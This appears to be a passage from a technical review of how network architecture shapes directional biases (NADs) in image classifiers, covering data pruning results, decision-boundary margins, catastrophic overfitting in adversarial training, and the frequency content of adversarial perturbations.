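When Movahedi and colleagues kept half of the ten-class CIFAR-10 training set, ResNet-18 was slightly more accurate if they removed the photographs with the lowest scores xᵀGx/‖x‖² than if they removed photographs at random. The table below includes their tests with other networks and other amounts of data. Each cell gives the test accuracy after random removal, followed by the accuracy after removing the lowest-scoring photographs.

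| Photographs removed | LeNet | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 61.7%, 62.5% | 75.8%, 77.0% | 57.5%, 58.4% |
| 50% | 56.6%, 58.5% | 71.8%, 73.2% | 51.5%, 52.2% |
| 70% | 52.4%, 53.5% | 65.1%, 66.2% | 45.5%, 46.5% |
| 90% | 45.1%, 45.9% | 52.4%, 54.4% | 35.6%, 36.2% |

The score gave better results in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.6 and 2 percentage points. ResNet-18's accuracy after random removal rises by 4 points when the training set grows from 25,000 to 35,000 photographs, so the 1.4-point gain from using the score at 25,000 is about as large as the gain from adding 3,500 random photographs.

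Movahedi and colleagues call the improvement modest. They note that the score does not measure whether the favoured content of a photograph helps to identify its class, and that using the score may discard photographs with rare features that the network would need. A score that accounted for both might do better.

The gains don't show that each architecture needs its own selection. Most CNNs favour low frequencies, so high-scoring photographs may often just be smooth ones with a clear subject, which could be good training examples for any network. Training each network on the photographs selected for the other two would show how much of the gain depends on the architecture. Another useful comparison would be to rank the photographs by their share of low-frequency content, which doesn't require computing G.

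## What directional bias implies for adversarial perturbations

If an architecture influences which features a network uses, it should also influence which small changes to an image alter the prediction. By definition, an untrained network's score responds most strongly, on average, to changes along the top eigenvectors of its input-gradient covariance. If training then puts the decision boundary across those directions, small perturbations along them should flip the prediction. Experiments only partly support the idea that training does this. Nobody appears to have published a study that directly compares an architecture's NADs with the adversarial perturbations of trained networks.

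### Sensitivity before training

Moving an image x along a unit vector v brings the score to zero after a distance of about

|f(x)| / |vᵀ∇f(x)|.

Directions with high expected power tend to have steeper slopes, so they tend to need a shorter step.

A strong preference for a few directions doesn't make a network easier to fool overall. Suppose two networks both have gradients of length 1. One spreads its response evenly over 1,024 directions, which gives a typical slope of 1/32 ≈ 0.03 along each. The other responds to only ten directions, with a typical slope of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. A perturbation along one of those ten directions can be about a tenth as long as a perturbation along a single direction in the first network. But an attacker who can compute the gradient will step along it, and the required length is then |f(x)| for both networks, so the directional preference makes the perturbation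 more predictable but no smaller.

The effect of an adversarial perturbation depends on the gradient's size as well as its direction. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) proves that, for many standard architectures at initialisation, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries grows as the square root of the number of inputs. This sum determines how far an attacker can move the score by changing every pixel by a fixed small amount. Going from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 pixels makes the sum about four times larger, regardless of the architecture's directional bias.

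Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a large step to compute their published NADs, so these NADs are a less direct guide to small perturbations than the covariance itself.

### Where trained networks put their boundaries

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez et al. (2020) measured the margins of trained networks, which are the distances from images to the decision boundary. They used DeepFool, an attack that treats the boundary as flat, steps to the nearest point on it and repeats until the prediction changes. They restricted the steps to chosen sets of directions to measure a separate margin for each set.

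The first test used a fully connected network with ten hidden layers. The data had 100 dimensions, with one discriminative direction and noise in the other 99. The network classified every test example correctly.

| Directions allowed in the perturbation | Median margin |
|---|---|
| The discriminative direction | 2.5 |
| All 99 other directions together | 12.4 |
| Three random directions | 27.9 |
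| Three random directions perpendicular to the discriminative one | 102 |

(The printed formula puts the two classes at +5 and −5, which would give a margin of about 5 along the discriminative direction. A median of 2.5 suggests that the classes were 5 apart in total.)

The network had learned to respond mainly to the discriminative direction. The margin along random directions was smaller when they could include a small component of that direction, so random directions again do not show clearly which directions a network uses.

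A fully connected network has no preferred directions of its own, so these margins reflect the data. To test whether the same is true of CNNs, the group measured margins from low to high image frequencies in networks they trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and in existing networks trained on ImageNet. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. Either an architecture that favours low frequencies or data whose useful content lies there could explain this pattern.

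The group then swapped the low and high frequencies in all the images and trained new networks. The margins swapped too, so the data largely determine which directions have small margins. The new margins did not exactly mirror the old ones. The architecture may account for the difference, but the experiment did not test this.

On CIFAR-10, in contrast, DenseNet-121 had fairly similar margins across the spectrum, which suggests that it used features at all frequencies. When it was trained on images with the high frequencies removed, its margins at those frequencies became large, but its accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only about 3 percentage points. A network trained on the full images scored only 27.45% on images without high frequencies.

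These experiments show that CNNs can adapt their decision boundaries to the data. NADs may still matter when several directions in the data are useful, because the network can then rely on some and not others.

### A choice between two directions

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested such a choice in the 2021 study that also combined photographs with a linear channel. In this experiment, both channels were synthetic. The first came from D(v₁) with signal strength 1 and the second from D(v₂) with signal strength 0.5. Both had noise with σ = 1, and their labels always matched. Either channel alone was enough to classify every image correctly.

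They trained ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images for each combination of NADs, then tested it with both channels present and with one set to zero. They also plotted the decision boundary in the plane of v₁ and v₂.

When both directions were early NADs, the boundary was close to the maximum-margin boundary, which uses both signals. For many other combinations, the network used only the channel with the earlier NAD, even when the signal in the other channel was twice as strong. LeNet's boundary also changed with the NAD indices, but an MLP's boundary depended mostly on the stronger signal regardless of the indices.

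The margins follow from the signal strengths. In the plane of v₁ and v₂, the two classes lie at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). For a flat boundary through zero that weights the two projections by a and b, the distance from either class is

(a + 0.5b) / √(a² + b²).

This gives three cases:

| Signals used | Weights (a, b) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with the widest margin | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 |
| Only the stronger | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
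| Only the weaker | (0, 1) | 0.50 |

All three boundaries classify every image correctly, but the perturbation needed to fool the last is less than half the size of the one needed to fool the first. The architecture can therefore more than halve a network's robustness without changing its test accuracy. The group measured accuracies and plotted boundaries but did not run attacks here, so the margins are calculated for ideal flat boundaries. Equal accuracy is also not guaranteed, since ResNet-18 did worse when both directions were late NADs, as it did on D(v) with a single late direction.

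The linear theory of early training suggests why a network can rely more on the weaker signal. In that theory, the response to each signal initially grows at a rate proportional to the signal's strength times the eigenvalue of its direction. The weights a and b are then in the ratio λ₁ : 0.5λ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the eigenvalues for v₁ and v₂. The table gives the margin of the resulting boundary, ignoring the noise.

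| λ₁/λ₂ | Margin early in training |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 |

With equal eigenvalues, as in an MLP, the boundary early in training already has the widest margin. A bias against the weak signal narrows the margin only slightly, while a bias against the strong signal can narrow it by more than half. This calculation covers only the start of training, but it ranks the outcomes in the same order as the experiment.

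A network without preferred directions can also end up with a needlessly small margin. In another experiment from *Hold me tight!*, an MLP could separate the classes with a flat boundary along one direction or with a series of alternating bands along another. The bands would have left a margin of about 5. The MLP used them when the signal for the flat boundary was very weak, but it switched abruptly to the flat boundary once that signal's strength exceeded 0.5. At a strength of 1, the flat boundary left a margin of at most 1. The small margin came from a preference for a simple boundary, so poor robustness alone is not evidence of a directional bias.

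### Sensitivity that training leaves behind

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude from their margin measurements that networks create boundaries only where they find discriminative features. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved a limit to this claim in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. When the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, a two-layer network still has large gradients in directions perpendicular to it after standard training, even though the data do not vary in those directions. Small perturbations perpendicular to the subspace can change the network's predictions.

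Without a penalty on large weights, gradient descent changes the weight vector of each first-layer unit only by adding multiples of the training images, so any part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to all of those images never changes.

Suppose a linear classifier gives every image a score of +1 or −1 and has a slope of 1 along the direction it has learned. It also has leftover slopes of 0.1 in each of 900 directions that the data never use. These don't affect its accuracy, but they increase the gradient's length to √(1 + 900 × 0.01) ≈ 3.2, which reduces the margin from 1 to 0.32. Halving the leftover slopes raises the margin to 0.55. Melamed and colleagues likewise found that smaller initial weights and a penalty on large weights both improve robustness.

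The initial geometry can also affect adversarial perturbations through leftover sensitivity, which does not require the network to learn any feature. In an MLP, this sensitivity would be equally strong in every unused direction. In a CNN, it might be strongest along the unused directions that the architecture favours, although the theorem does not cover CNNs. In the experiment on CIFAR-10 without high frequencies, DenseNet-121 became insensitive to the frequencies missing from its training images, which suggests that the effect may be weaker in CNNs. A convolutional kernel acts on all frequencies at once, so training on low frequencies also changes the response to high ones.

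### Added features in adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to increase the margin by perturbing each training image to raise the loss and then training on the result. The version that needs the least compute calculates one gradient and moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. Versions that take several smaller steps need more compute. With the single-step attack, a network may gain robustness for several epochs and then lose all of it within a few updates, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

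Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused this failure deliberately by adding a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class. This resembles the carrier experiment, except that the test images also had the patterns. The outcome depended on the strength β of the patterns relative to the largest change that the attack could make to a pixel:

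- When β was much smaller, the network ignored the patterns and its robustness hardly changed.
- When β was much larger, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification.
- When the two were similar, robust accuracy fell to zero, even at attack sizes of 4/255 and 6/255, for which training on the original images does not fail.

With patterns of strength 8/255 and an attack size of 6/255, ordinary training produced a network that used only the patterns. Multi-step adversarial training produced one that combined them with the photographs' own features. Single-step adversarial training at first produced a network that used both, but around the eighth epoch the network began to rely on the patterns alone.

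The researchers trace the collapse to curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. Combining the two kinds of features made the loss more curved. A single-step attack relies on the loss being nearly linear, so it stopped finding effective perturbations, and the network no longer had to be robust. The final curvature was 100 times that of the network trained with multi-step attacks. When the researchers removed the photographs' content along the directions of the patterns before training, the curvature stayed low and the collapse did not occur.

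The experiment shows that a feature can be easy to learn and useful for classification without being robust. It doesn't show that NADs determine which features cause the collapse. The patterns were mainly low-frequency waves, but patterns along random directions also caused collapse. Testing a pattern of fixed strength along each NAD in turn would show whether collapse is more likely along early NADs.

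The results also show that an attack can be a misleading guide to the features a network uses. Before the collapse, the single-step perturbations partly followed the added patterns. Afterwards they looked like noise, even though the network relied on the patterns more than before. On ImageNet-100, even a multi-step attack failed to find adversarial perturbations after the collapse, but AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, showed that the network was not robust.

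Adversarial training can increase margins in directions other than those it perturbs. *Hold me tight!* reports that when DenseNet-121 was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, the perturbations lay mostly at low frequencies, but the margins increased most at high frequencies.

### Local convolutions and high frequencies

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) give a different architectural explanation in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. They start from the theory of linear convolutional networks with kernels as wide as the image, in which deeper networks favour solutions with few frequencies, but depth does not determine which ones. They argue that small kernels add a bias towards high frequencies. A filter confined to a few pixels can't also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies, so its response spreads across the spectrum.

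To test this, they hid a class signal in the low, medium or high frequencies of CIFAR-10's training and test images. The table gives the test accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers. Without a hidden signal, such networks score around 40%. A locally connected network uses small kernels, as a CNN does, but has separate weights at each position.

| Network | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
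| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |
| Convolutional, image-wide kernels | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Convolutional, small kernels | 100% | 94% | 98% |

The signal strength differs between columns, so networks can be compared fairly only within a column. Only the network with small, shared kernels made good use of the medium and high frequencies. Its adversarial perturbations on ordinary CIFAR-10 also had more high-frequency energy than those of the other networks, and this effect increased with depth.

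The data mattered here too. The networks' perturbations did not differ in this way on MNIST, which has little useful high-frequency content.

Ortega Caro and colleagues also attacked vision transformers and a ResNet-18 whose training they had stopped at a similar accuracy, about 80%. The perturbations for the transformers had more energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet-18. Giving each image patch its own weights in the first layer lowered the frequencies further. But the attacks succeeded on at least 99.7% of images, so these changes in architecture affected the perturbations' frequencies much more than the networks' vulnerability.

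In both the local-convolution account and the NAD research, architecture affects which features a network learns, sharing weights across positions matters, and the data also play a part. The two differ on the mechanism and on which frequencies are favoured. NADs describe the biases of an untrained network, which pooling usually shifts towards low frequencies. The local-convolution account describes what happens during training, and its main comparison uses networks made of convolutional and fully connected layers.

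NADs can't predict the difference between small and image-wide kernels in that comparison. The trained networks produced very different perturbations, but before training, kernel size creates no directional preference in a linear network with wrap-around edges and no pooling or strides.

A likely reason is that small kernels can't separate frequencies sharply. The kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 favours low frequencies, but it still passes half the amplitude of a wave that repeats every four pixels. An image-wide kernel can keep the low frequencies and remove that wave completely. On this view, locality makes high frequencies harder to suppress when the network learns from photographs, but doesn't create a preference for them in an untrained network.

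The mostly high-frequency perturbations on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the fairly even margins that DenseNet-121 showed there, because there are many more high-frequency directions than low-frequency ones. In a 32 × 32 image, the lowest 16 frequencies along each axis account for only 256 of the 1,024 directions. If a linear classifier were equally sensitive to every direction, three quarters of the energy in its smallest adversarial perturbation would lie outside those 256. A mostly high-frequency perturbation therefore doesn't show that the margin is smaller along each high-frequency direction.

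### The missing comparison

The evidence links NADs to the features that networks learn, and those features to adversarial perturbations, but it doesn't establish that trained networks are most vulnerable along their architecture's early NADs. The main tests by Movahedi and colleagues don't establish this either, because they concern accuracy and changes in the geometry.

Even a trained network's gradient predicts its adversarial perturbations imperfectly. Ortega Caro and colleagues compared the frequency content of trained networks' gradients, or of their weights in the linear case, with that of their adversarial perturbations, and found rank correlations from 0.24 to 0.50. They suggest that a successful perturbation may use only some of the features a network has learned. NADs come from networks that have not seen any data, so they would probably predict perturbations less well than trained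 networks' gradients do.

Some perturbations work on many images. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) reports this for single Fourier waves, and *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports one perturbation that fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images, far more than random perturbations of comparable size did. This suggests that the decision boundary has a similar orientation near many images. The architecture could produce that similarity, but so could features that the images share.

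ResNet-18 is a good network for separating these explanations because its NADs are combs of regularly spaced frequencies. Photographs have no such combs, and small kernels would not create them. If the average spectrum of ResNet-18's adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10 had peaks at the same spacing, and the peaks moved when the network's total stride changed, the architecture would be the likely cause. If the spectrum were smooth, the NADs would have little influence on it.

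Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues warned that attackers could misuse NADs, including for evasion attacks, which alter the images given to a trained network. The carrier experiment altered only training data, so it did not test this risk.

NADs would be most useful to an attacker who knows the architecture but can't compute the trained network's gradient. This attacker has to try perturbations and observe the outputs, and could save queries by searching only the first 100 of 1,024 NADs. If those 100 contained 80% of the squared length of the trained network's gradient, a random step within them would typically change the score 2.9 times as much as a random step in the whole space. If they contained only 5%, it would change the score 0.7 times as much. The restriction would help only if the share exceeded 9.8%, which is what 100 random directions would contain on average. Anyone with a trained ResNet-18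 and the published NADs could measure the actual share.
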